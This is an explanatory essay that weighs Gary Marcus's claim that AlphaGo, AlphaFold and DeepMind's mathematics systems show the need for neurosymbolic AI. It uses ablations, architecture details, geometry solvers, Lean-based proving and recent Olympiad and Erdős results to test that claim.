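# Gary Marcus's claim that AlphaGo and AlphaFold vindicate neurosymbolic AI

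## What does Marcus claim, and what counts as neurosymbolic?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argues that Google DeepMind's best-known AI systems, including AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, succeed because they combine neural networks with symbolic AI. This combination is known as neurosymbolic AI. Marcus takes these systems as evidence that general intelligence will need it and that making neural networks larger will not be enough.

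A neural network is a model made of many adjustable numerical weights. A training procedure sets the weights by going through examples and repeatedly adjusting each weight to reduce the model's error. Deep learning is this method applied to networks with many layers. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a deep network trained to predict text. In symbolic AI, by contrast, programmers write explicit rules that operate on symbols, as in logic, algebra and ordinary computer code.

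Marcus uses the equation y = 3x + 2 as an example in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, an essay he published on his Substack in July 2025. The equation gives 11 when x is 3 and 9,000,002 when x is 3 million, whether or not anyone has tried those numbers before. A neural network learns the same relation from examples. If the training examples have x between 0 and 100, the network will probably do well on 57.5 even if that number was not among them, but nothing guarantees a sensible answer at 3 million.

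In 1998, Marcus ran a simple test of this, which he described in *Not on the Best Path*, a 2025 interview with the journalist Leah Hoffmann in Communications of the ACM. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, a task that a one-line program can do for any number. He trained them only on even numbers. The networks could copy some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed systematically on odd numbers. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so no training example had required a 1 in the last place.

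The experiment shows why someone would want a hybrid, although those networks had a single hidden layer and their failure does not establish what a 2026 model can do. Marcus thinks networks learn well but generalize poorly beyond their training data, while symbolic systems have the opposite strengths, so engineers should use both. He has argued this at least since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*.

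### The claim from 2018 to 2026

DeepMind's systems entered the argument with Marcus's *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). DeepMind had just introduced AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned from games against itself instead of human games, and had presented it as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus thought this badly overstated. To say what a blank slate would be, he wrote down a formula:

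cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. For a machine, "innate" means built in by the programmers before any learning. The formula works as a checklist. It can't be used to calculate anything, since Marcus leaves f unspecified and gives no unit for r. In a blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be almost nothing, say a rule for adjusting weights when a reward arrives. Everything else would come from experience. Even then, a could not be exactly zero. Marcus cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so every learner starts with a bias towards some ways of generalizing.

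AlphaGo Zero was nowhere near zero. Its programmers had supplied the rules of Go, the structure of the board, a sampling method that exploited the board's symmetries, and network layers suited to recognizing patterns of stones. They had also supplied Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores moves and replies as a branching tree and keeps statistics on which branches turn out well. Marcus called the result "a deeply structured hybrid" and said it was close to the sort of architecture he had been advocating. (Confusingly, he called the whole AlphaGo family "AlphaStar", a name DeepMind later gave to a different system that plays StarCraft.)

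DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had learned from the pixels and the score, with no rules and no tree search. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried this system on Go, that it had failed, and that nobody had reported the failure. If so, he reasoned, AlphaGo's better play must come partly from the extra structure. This inference depends on an experiment he only supposed had taken place. He considered his negative argument, that DeepMind had removed less human knowledge than it professed, stronger than his positive argument, that adding the right structure had made the systems better. He called the starting point of the positive argument a "speculation" and did not know how far the argument generalized. His later essays rely mostly on the positive argument.

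In July 2024 DeepMind announced that two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, called both of them neurosymbolic. DeepMind had itself described AlphaGeometry as a language model working with a symbolic deduction engine. For AlphaProof, Marcus relied on his understanding that a language model fed a search through proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. He also made his strongest claim on the subject in this essay: "There can be no path to AGI without neurosymbolic AI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can reason and learn across domains as well as people can. He added that hybrids were no panacea, and that in this case people had translated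 the problems into formal language for the machine.

Marcus added AlphaFold to his list after work on it won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In an early 2025 post, *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he counted the prize as a victory for neurosymbolic techniques. In a July 2025 Substack essay, he listed AlphaGo, AlphaFold, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry alongside language models that run Python code, and concluded that neurosymbolic AI would be a major part of the field's future. He also wrote that neurosymbolic AI is "not one thing, but many", and that it is likely to be necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

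Marcus is more careful in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026), an academic paper written with the Edinburgh computer scientist Vaishak Belle. They call DeepMind's olympiad systems neuro-symbolic without qualification, but describe AlphaFold as "a differentiable approach" with many geometric and domain constraints in its design, which puts it "very much in the spirit of" neuro-symbolic modelling. Differentiable means that training can adjust the system's parts by following gradients, the slopes that show which way to move each weight. In April 2026, Marcus again left out the qualification in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, where he listed AlphaFold as a neurosymbolic system and added Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to the list.

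The wavering over AlphaFold matters because some of Marcus's opponents separate neural from symbolic systems by whether they can be trained with gradients. In a post that Marcus quotes, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objected that logical reasoning is discrete and non-differentiable, and so incompatible with gradient-based learning. Anyone who divides the field this way will see a system trained by gradients from end to end as a neural network with a clever design.

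### Three claims, and the evidence each one needs

Marcus makes three claims: DeepMind's systems are hybrids, the symbolic part explains their success, and AGI will need hybrids of this kind. A reader can accept the first claim and doubt the other two, or accept the first two and still think they have little bearing on AGI.

Whether a system is a hybrid depends on its design and on how "hybrid" is defined. One can answer the question without an experiment, by reading the technical paper to see which parts are neural and which are not, and then picking a definition.

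Testing whether the symbolic part explains a system's success requires experiments, especially ablations, in which researchers remove one part of the system and measure how much performance drops. A hybrid's symbolic component might contribute very little, or it might contribute a great deal now but be replaceable by a larger network later. Marcus needs to rule out both possibilities because he is arguing against scaling, the strategy of improving models mainly by using more computation, data and parameters. If further scaling could make up for removing the symbolic component, the drop in performance would not be evidence against scaling.

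No number of successful hybrids can establish Marcus's claim that AGI requires a hybrid. AlphaGo shows that a hybrid is enough for Go, but not that Go requires one, let alone that everything else does. Marcus himself warned against a similar generalization in 2018, when he argued against DeepMind that a small set of built-in machinery might suffice for a narrow category of tasks without sufficing for all of them. His case about AGI draws instead on the errors of purely neural systems, from mistakes with odd numbers in 1998 to the facts that chatbots invent. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a 2025 Scientific American feature reprinted from Nature, reports that the vast majority of members who answered a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also doubted that neural networks alone would match human intelligence. Such expectations are weaker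 evidence than a task that networks demonstrably cannot learn.

Marcus's thesis has also changed. In 2018 it was about what designers build in, while in the later essays it is about symbols. The tree search in AlphaGo is both built in and symbolic, but convolution is only built in. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detector at every position on the board, so that a shape the network learns in one corner is recognizable in another. The designers fix this arrangement before training starts, but it contains no explicit rules or symbols, only weights that gradients adjust, and it is standard in image recognition. Marcus was right to count convolution in the 2018 paper as evidence on a par with tree search, because his thesis then was about innateness, but convolution doesn't support the later claim about symbols.

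Marcus remarks in the same paper that people probably learn to search through moves and replies and are not born with the skill. If so, a symbolic procedure can be learned, and a machine that learned one from data would support the value of symbols but undermine the case for building them in.

So an experiment showing that AlphaFold gets worse without its built-in geometry would support Marcus's 2018 claim, but it would support his 2025 claim only if the geometry is symbolic. "Built in" is also a loose criterion, as Marcus acknowledges, because practically every network has innate assumptions, down to the number of layers and the learning rate. If all of those count, no system is a blank slate and the thesis is trivially true. The more interesting question is how much structure is built in, and what kind.

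### Narrow and wide definitions

The best-known classification of neurosymbolic systems, proposed by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, has six types, which *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists from least to most integrated. AlphaGo belongs to the second type, in which a symbolic problem solver calls a neural network as a subroutine to guide it. The next three types are systems in which the two parts work side by side, networks whose training follows symbolic rules, and networks with rules encoded in their weights or in the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The sixth type is full integration, which, according to Kautz, nobody had yet achieved.

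So AlphaGo counts as neurosymbolic, though it isn't a very advanced example. But the lowest level of the classification corresponds to conventional neural networks, so treating every level as neurosymbolic would include the systems that Marcus wants to contrast with hybrids.

François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, wrote in a post quoted in Marcus's Substack essay that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic, that AlphaGo was too, and that "these are universally accepted definitions." Many researchers do use the term this way, but *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* notes that several rival taxonomies have appeared and that none is generally accepted. The broad usage can also obscure real differences between systems. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) groups AlphaGo, AlphaFold and AlphaProof under "neuro-guided search" and describes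 the family as combining neural learning with Monte Carlo tree search, although AlphaFold does no tree search.

At the narrow end are researchers for whom "symbolic" means logic. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, complain of an "alphabet soup" of systems and return to what they call the original and stricter interpretation, the principled integration of neural learning with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning. They then make it exact. A neurosymbolic model has a logical language and a belief function, usually a neural network, and inference means computing

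F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

where φ is a sentence in the language and ω is one complete way the world might be, with a value for every symbol. The logic function l picks out the worlds that satisfy the sentence, the belief function b says how much weight the network gives each of them, and m is the measure used for adding up. With finitely many worlds the integral is just a sum.

Their running example is the sentence "if happy, then coffee or a publication". A network takes a camera image of a mathematics department and outputs a probability for each of the three symbols. Suppose it outputs 0.8 for happy, 0.5 for coffee and 0.4 for a publication, and treat the three as independent. Only one of the eight possible worlds violates the sentence, the one with happiness but neither coffee nor a publication, and its probability is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. The logic thus determines how the network's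 probabilities combine, giving the sentence a probability of 1 − 0.24 = 0.76.

AlphaGo does not obviously compute anything of this form, because its network guides a search through moves rather than weighing the worlds in which a sentence is true. De Smet and De Raedt allow that their definition extends in principle to other formal languages, so perhaps someone could make it fit Go. But they fit 26 existing frameworks to the definition in their comparison table, and none of DeepMind's Alpha systems is among them. AlphaFold seems even further from the definition, since it has no logical sentences to evaluate.

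Belle and Marcus know this literature and favor a broad definition, calling the field a "broad church". In a footnote, they ask whether adding a Python interpreter to a language model counts as neuro-symbolic in the same way as adding a SAT solver, but say they "gloss over the point". A SAT solver is a program that checks whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. This is logical reasoning under any definition, whereas a Python interpreter runs whatever code it receives, whether that code proves a theorem or draws a picture.

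Marcus has at times used the term more broadly than either case requires. In an early 2025 post he credited neurosymbolic techniques for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because its training used a rule-based system to check some classes of answers. Those rules score answers during training and are not part of the finished network. He still excludes a few systems. In his July 2025 essay he treats GPT-2 as a pure language model, GPT-4 as probably not one, and OpenAI's o3 as certainly not one when it runs code. By that usage, nearly every leading language model of late 2026 is neurosymbolic when it runs Python code, including models whose developers credit their progress to scaling.

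## How much do search and built-in structure explain AlphaGo and AlphaFold?

AlphaGo is a hybrid under most of these definitions, and AlphaFold only under the broader ones. To test how much the non-neural parts contribute, researchers have removed or replaced many of the parts that Marcus credits.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 had two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions, and a tree search that used both. DeepMind first trained the move network to predict human experts' moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which merged the two networks into one and trained it entirely on games the program played against itself.

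Given a position, this network outputs a probability P for every possible move and a value v, which estimates how likely the player to move is to win. At first the weights are random and the outputs are useless. The tree search improves on them. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, and each simulation works its way down from the current position through possible moves and replies, always taking the move with the highest score on this formula:

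Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

N is the number of earlier simulations that took the move, and Q is the average value of the positions they went on to reach. The total visits are the sum of N over all the moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates N and Q for every move along the path.

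Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 35 visits, 30 to move A and 5 to move B. Move A has a Q of 0.50 and a P of 0.6, so it scores 0.50 + 0.6 × √35 / 31, or about 0.61. Move B has a Q of 0.55 and a P of 0.3, so it scores 0.55 + 0.3 × √35 / 6, or about 0.85. The next simulation therefore tries B, even though the network gave A twice the probability. Each visit to B shrinks its bonus. If B's Q stayed at 0.55, A would be ahead again after about 20 more visits to B.

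After the last simulation, the program picks its move according to the visit counts. The shares of visits also become the training target for P, and the winner of the game becomes the target for v. If the network gave B a probability of 0.3 and the search made 70% of its visits there, training pushes the network's output for B towards 0.7. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which produces better targets. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

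### What AlphaGo Zero loses without search

Silver and colleagues also rated the fully trained network without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability. On the Elo scale they used, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network without search rated 3,055 and the full program 5,185, a gap of 2,130 points, at which the weaker player would almost never win.

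That is good evidence for Marcus, with two qualifications. First, the network's rating without search, 3,055, is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which searched using 176 graphics processors. Second, the network had learned from the results of searches, so the experiment removed search from play but not from training.

The network also matters a great deal. The DeepMind team tested different networks with the same search. Replacing the older convolutional network with a residual one, which has shortcuts between layers, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the move and value networks added about 600 more. Earlier Go programs had combined tree search with a lot of handcrafted Go knowledge and reached only a strong amateur level. So AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from combining search with a network, as Marcus holds, but one could credit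 the network as fairly as the search.

More human knowledge also didn't always help. AlphaGo Master had the same network design, search and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it also used handcrafted features and began its training on human games. It had a rating of 4,858 and lost a match to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. The two programs differed in several ways, so the match doesn't show which piece of human knowledge held Master back, if any did.

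### The Atari comparison, MuZero and chess without search

DeepMind's published list of the domain knowledge in AlphaGo Zero overlaps heavily with the list Marcus drew up in 2018. DeepMind left out tree search because its list covers only what programmers would have to replace before the system could learn a different game. The search did not need replacing, and AlphaZero, the next version, used it for chess and shogi as well as Go. DeepMind did stop using board symmetry for chess, where rotating the board changes the position, and Marcus counts that decision as human knowledge too.

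The Atari system that Marcus compared with AlphaGo also did not use a game's symmetries to create extra training data. He guessed that this system had failed at Go, and his only reason was that DeepMind could so easily have tried it.

Other experiments give indirect, conflicting evidence about the guess. NeuroGo and RLGO, two older programs that learned Go from self-play without AlphaGo Zero's kind of search-based training, reached a weak amateur level, though both were tiny by later standards and RLGO was not a neural network. But in DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper, from 2016, a deep network trained on human games and then by self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong search program, without doing any search itself. A network can evidently play respectable Go without search, though this one was still far weaker than AlphaGo Zero.

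In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which learns a model of the game instead of being given the rules. One learned function turns the board or screen into an internal state, another predicts the next state and reward after a move, and a third outputs move probabilities and a value. The tree search runs over these predicted states rather than a game simulator, although the program still receives the list of legal moves in the actual position. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on the standard set of Atari games.

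Marcus had expected that a system for both board games and Atari would need more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems. MuZero, which plays both, needed less than AlphaZero because it learned its model of the rules. But it still used search, and more search during play helped it a lot at Go and only a little on Atari. This fits Marcus's remark that Atari games mostly reward short-term tactics, while Go requires something like a tree search.

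In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer, the general-purpose kind of network behind language models, to play chess without any search. They used positions from ten million human games. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the best estimate. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The transformer has no convolutional layers either. In 2018 Marcus had written that he would be "astonished" if a Go program did as well, for similar training time, without convolution or something that did the same job. The chess result doesn't settle whether he was right about Go, but it makes convolution look less essential.

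The network's training labels came from Stockfish, a chess engine built around tree search, so it learned to reproduce the results of a search. It also remained weaker than Stockfish. The experiment shows that a large enough network can absorb much of what a search finds and then play very well without one, but not that it could become that good without training data produced by search. Marcus wrote in 2018 that DeepMind had been unable to succeed at complex board games without building in trees. His claim no longer holds for playing the game, but these results don't refute it for training.

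### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

AlphaFold has no game tree, but its designers built in a different kind of structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape from the sequence of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported that its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms in CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind prediction contest, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

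AlphaFold first uses conventional software to search databases for related sequences from other organisms and align them. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that vary together in the alignment are likely to be close in space.

The alignment then passes through 48 blocks of attention layers, in which each element of the input draws information from other elements, with weights that the network computes. The blocks refine both the alignment and a table with one entry for every pair of residues. If residue i is 5 ångströms from residue k, and k is 6 from j, then i and j can't be more than 11 apart. No possible object has distances that break this rule. So in the triangle updates, when the network updates its entry for i and j, it also reads the entries that link each of them to a third residue k.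 The designers fixed which entries each update reads, but training determines how the network uses them, and nothing forces the distances to obey the rule.

Finally, a structure module treats each residue as a rigid body with a position and an orientation. All the residues start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them into place. It uses invariant point attention, whose results don't depend on which way the whole protein is facing. The network then outputs atomic coordinates. It can feed its output back in and run again up to three times, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling.

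A 2024 review, *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, calls AlphaFold 2 an end-to-end differentiable system, which is accurate for the steps from the alignment to the coordinates. The triangle updates are numerical operations with learned weights, and they resemble AlphaGo's convolutions more than its symbolic tree search.

Belle and Marcus, who defend AlphaFold as neurosymbolic in spirit, mention loss functions and background knowledge as the connection. An extra loss term used late in AlphaFold 2's training fits this description well, because it penalizes bond geometry that chemistry rules out. The term encodes a human-written rule that shapes the network's weights, an approach that Kautz's classification includes.

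### Which parts AlphaFold 2 needs

Two stages of AlphaFold 2 are symbolic in the sense that they are ordinary programs. The last stage adjusts the predicted atoms with handwritten equations for physical forces. Jumper and colleagues found that it removes impossible details but does not improve accuracy on their main measures. The other is the database search, which collects related protein sequences into an alignment. AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on this search, and its accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. Removing either of two large databases lowered accuracy by less than one point on a 100-point scale, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, and by more than 20 for a few proteins. However, the search supplies the network with evidence and does no reasoning about how the protein folds, so it is weak support for a case for symbolic reasoning.

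The built-in geometry is harder to assess, because its parts can compensate for each other. AlphaFold 2 has two kinds of triangle update, and a network with only one of them still predicts structures very accurately, though both together do better. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper before publication, describes a similar pattern in its other ablations in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021). He was shocked that removing invariant point attention made so little difference. On his reading, removing recycling alone also did little, but removing both invariant point attention and recycling caused a considerable drop, especially for proteins with few known relatives. Testing only the removal of invariant point attention would therefore have suggested that reasoning in three dimensions was not worthwhile.

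AlQuraishi saw a lesson for other scientific problems in how AlphaFold 2 used geometric knowledge. Many researchers, including his own group, had been trying to impose geometric rules such as the triangle inequality mathematically. DeepMind instead used the same knowledge to decide which parts of the network should exchange information, and left the rest to learning. He also thought DeepMind had succeeded more through clever design and engineering than through brute computing power. This strongly supports Marcus's 2018 claim about built-in structure, but it gives much weaker support to his later claim about symbols, because the successful method didn't state the rules explicitly.

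### Taking structure out of AlphaFold

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, removed much of this design. They had noticed that stripping most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module had "only a modest effect" on accuracy, and they wanted a system that could also handle DNA, RNA and small molecules. AlphaFold 3 replaces the module with a diffusion model, which starts from random atomic positions and removes the noise step by step. It has no rigid bodies for residues and no built-in treatment of rotation. It also drops the penalty for impossible bonds, which was the part of AlphaFold 2 that best matched Belle and Marcus's defense.

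Accuracy still rose, for single proteins as well as for complexes. The team changed many things at once, so the gain doesn't prove that the old parts were useless. AlphaFold 3 also kept much of the earlier design. It still needs alignments, though it processes them much less, and its accuracy still drops when they contain few sequences. *Architectural highlights of AlphaFold3*, a post on Blopig, the blog of a protein informatics group at Oxford, points out that the model also kept the triangle updates.

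A drawback of the simpler design is that diffusion models tend to hallucinate. AlphaFold 3 would invent plausible compact shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed structure. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by also training it on predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes. In those predictions, the unstructured regions appear as long, extended loops, which AlphaFold 3 learned to copy.

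Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, using a model built from standard transformer blocks. It has no alignments, no table of residue pairs and no triangle updates. It learns about rotation from randomly rotated training examples. It gets information about evolution from ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences, which the team left unchanged. ESMFold, an earlier system from Meta, is a useful comparison because it also uses ESM2 but keeps a pair table and triangle updates like AlphaFold's. The scores below are average TM-scores, which measure how well the overall predicted shape matches the real one, with 1 as a perfect match.

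| System | Evolutionary information | Triangle updates | CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | CASP14 (70 proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignments | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | Language model | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | Language model | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

Blopig's *Is attention all you need for protein folding?* describes SimpleFold as a little less accurate than AlphaFold 2 and much faster. That is fair for CAMEO22, but the accuracy gap is large on the harder CASP14 proteins. AlphaFold 2's triangle updates are probably not the main reason, because ESMFold also has them and does slightly worse than SimpleFold on CASP14. The alignments look more important. But these comparisons are between whole systems with different training data, and a proper ablation would change one part at a time.

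Scaling improved SimpleFold slowly. Going from 360 million to 3 billion parameters raised its CASP14 score from 0.674 to 0.720, and the largest model also trained on about four times as much data as the others. Its score was still 0.125 below AlphaFold 2's.

Even SimpleFold isn't free of built-in knowledge. It groups atoms by residue, and a rule-based chemistry program supplies a reference shape for each amino acid. But it relies on built-in knowledge most through its training data. Only about 160,000 of its training structures came from laboratory experiments, and the other 8.6 million or more were predictions made by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. A plain network thus learned mostly from the output of networks with built-in geometry, much as the chess network learned from Stockfish. AlphaFold 2 could reach high accuracy from experimental structures alone, although training on some 350,000 of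 its own predictions improved it further. Its built-in geometry seems to have compensated for the scarcity of experimental structures, whereas SimpleFold needed millions of predicted structures that did not exist until systems like AlphaFold 2 produced them.

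## Does mathematics by AI still depend on symbolic systems?

AlphaFold is a poor test of Marcus's claim about symbols because its built-in geometry is mostly learned arithmetic. DeepMind's mathematics systems are a better test because they contain programs that reason by explicit logical rules, which count as symbolic even under a narrow definition. Such a program can find steps of a proof, supply the examples or rewards from which a network learns, or check the result. Finding steps supports Marcus's claim more than checking does, because without a program to find steps, the system may produce no proof at all. Without a checker, it would still find the same proofs, although people would have less reason to trust them.

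### Olympiad geometry with and without a language model

AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), alternates between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies rules of geometry and algebra until it reaches the goal or can deduce nothing new. If it hasn't reached the goal, the language model proposes a new point or line to add to the diagram, and the engine resumes.

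Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine cannot find a proof using only these three points, so the language model proposes a fourth, D, the midpoint of BC. Now BD = DC by construction, AB = AC is given, and AD is a side of both smaller triangles. Triangles ABD and ACD therefore have three matching sides, so they are congruent, and their angles at B and C are equal.

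AlphaGeometry's language model doesn't write any of the deductions. It proposes additions to the diagram, such as a midpoint, which may be useless but can't be false because they aren't claims. In his 2024 essay on the olympiad systems, Marcus grouped AlphaGeometry with systems that use formal reasoning to vet a language model's solutions. This understates the support for his own claim, because the symbolic engine produces the whole proof apart from the added points. The engine also produced the training data by deducing what it could from random diagrams, then tracing each conclusion back to the points needed to prove it. Any of those points that the statement didn't mention became examples of useful constructions.

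AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a symbolic engine, solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, close to the human gold medallists' average of 25.9. Without the language model, the engine solved 14, or 18 with handwritten rules for choosing constructions, which suggests that both parts matter.

Later solvers made the neural half look less necessary. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, used a technique from the 1970s that turns geometry into polynomials. With B at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at (u, v), AB = AC becomes 4u − 4 = 0, and the equality of the angles at B and C becomes v(2 − 2u) = 0. The second polynomial is the first multiplied by −v/2, so it is zero whenever the first is. This proves the theorem without adding a midpoint. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry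 Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, presented HAGeo, a solver that uses no neural network. It still adds points, but chooses them with handwritten heuristics.

| Solver | Neural part | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | None | 14 |
| Engine with handwritten construction rules | None | 18 |
| Wu's method with older deduction methods | None | 21 |
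| AlphaGeometry | Language model | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | Language model | 27 |
| HAGeo | None | 28 |

In chess, a network learned much of what search had found, whereas in geometry, symbolic programs replaced the network. This is strong evidence that symbolic systems can find proofs, but it somewhat weakens the claim that success comes from combining them with networks. However, the later solvers' designers knew the 30 problems in advance, and geometry suits symbolic methods unusually well.

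Another such area is working out which algebraic laws imply which others. Shreyas Srinivas, replying to Gadgil (2026) in *Discussion*, a thread among Lean users, recalled a joint project on this problem in which modern AI had been "next to useless" while classical theorem provers excelled. He was describing older models than those of late 2026.

### AlphaProof and rewards from Lean

No method like Wu's covers mathematics in general, so DeepMind's AlphaProof has to learn which proof steps to try. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it applies AlphaZero's loop of search and learning to proofs in Lean. The "position" is the list of statements still to prove, and a "move" is a line of Lean code that simplifies a statement or splits it up. To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, one move might split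 the problem into two cases, n even and n odd. Lean carries out valid moves and rejects the rest. When no statements remain, the proof is complete, and the network learns from the moves that produced it.

Lean therefore helps AlphaProof in all three roles, and its role in providing rewards is probably the hardest to replace. The rules of Go determine who has won, but there is no similar automatic check for a proof in ordinary English. A network trained on unreliable grades could learn to write proofs that are convincing but wrong.

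Training also required far more problems in Lean than people had written. Hubert and colleagues used a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to turn about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. A mistranslation does little harm in training, because the result is still a statement the system can try to prove or refute. In a competition, a mistranslation would mean solving the wrong problem, and people translated the problems at the 2024 Olympiad.

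AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, an improved version of the geometry system, reached their silver-medal standard that year by solving four of the six problems, according to Google DeepMind (2024). They scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the competition's hardest problem. The computation took two to three days, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, while the human contestants had four and a half hours per session.

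Removing Lean from AlphaProof to test how much it contributes would make little sense, because the system would have no legal moves and no rewards. The closest substitute is to compare AlphaProof with systems that tackled the same kind of problem in ordinary language.

### Gold medals in ordinary language

In July 2025, new models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for gold. The South China Morning Post described both as general-purpose reasoning models that worked in natural language. Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both scored 35 of 42 and failed only on problem 6. The Olympiad certified Google's result. OpenAI had not entered, and GDN Online reported that it relied on grades from three outside medallists. Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher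 who announced its score, said that the model had used no tools or internet access.

This result is hard to reconcile with Marcus's 2024 essay, which called language models "constitutionally incapable of checking their own work". He concluded that engineers must either abandon them or build them into larger systems that reason better. A year later, two language models each wrote five complete proofs without correction from a symbolic system.

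In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl pointed out that such models often generate many solutions and submit the one they grade highest, an option human contestants don't have. She also quoted the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said that the Olympiad could not validate the companies' methods or the amount of computation they had used. These are good reasons not to rank the models against teenagers, but they give less support to Marcus's claim, because a model that grades its own attempts is still not using a symbolic checker.

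Riehl reported that some companies used Lean that year. The start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems, and ByteDance solved four. These systems needed specially worded questions and days of work. Lean made their proofs more certain, but the systems did not score higher than the models that worked in English.

Symbolic systems may still have helped train the gold-medal models. Neither company has published its full training method, and ordinary programs can score many mathematical answers automatically. If the companies used such scores as rewards, a model could owe some of its skill to symbolic systems even if it used none outside its network during the exam. The 2025 results therefore show that a model doesn't need Lean to find an Olympiad proof, but not whether Lean is useful in training.

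### An 80-year-old conjecture, without Lean

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and research problems don't. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably rescaled grid gives

n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would happen for every arrangement.

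In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create many more differences of length 1.

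OpenAI says this was the work of a general-purpose model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result the first produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. By OpenAI's account, no formal system found or checked the steps, which makes this the clearest case against Marcus.

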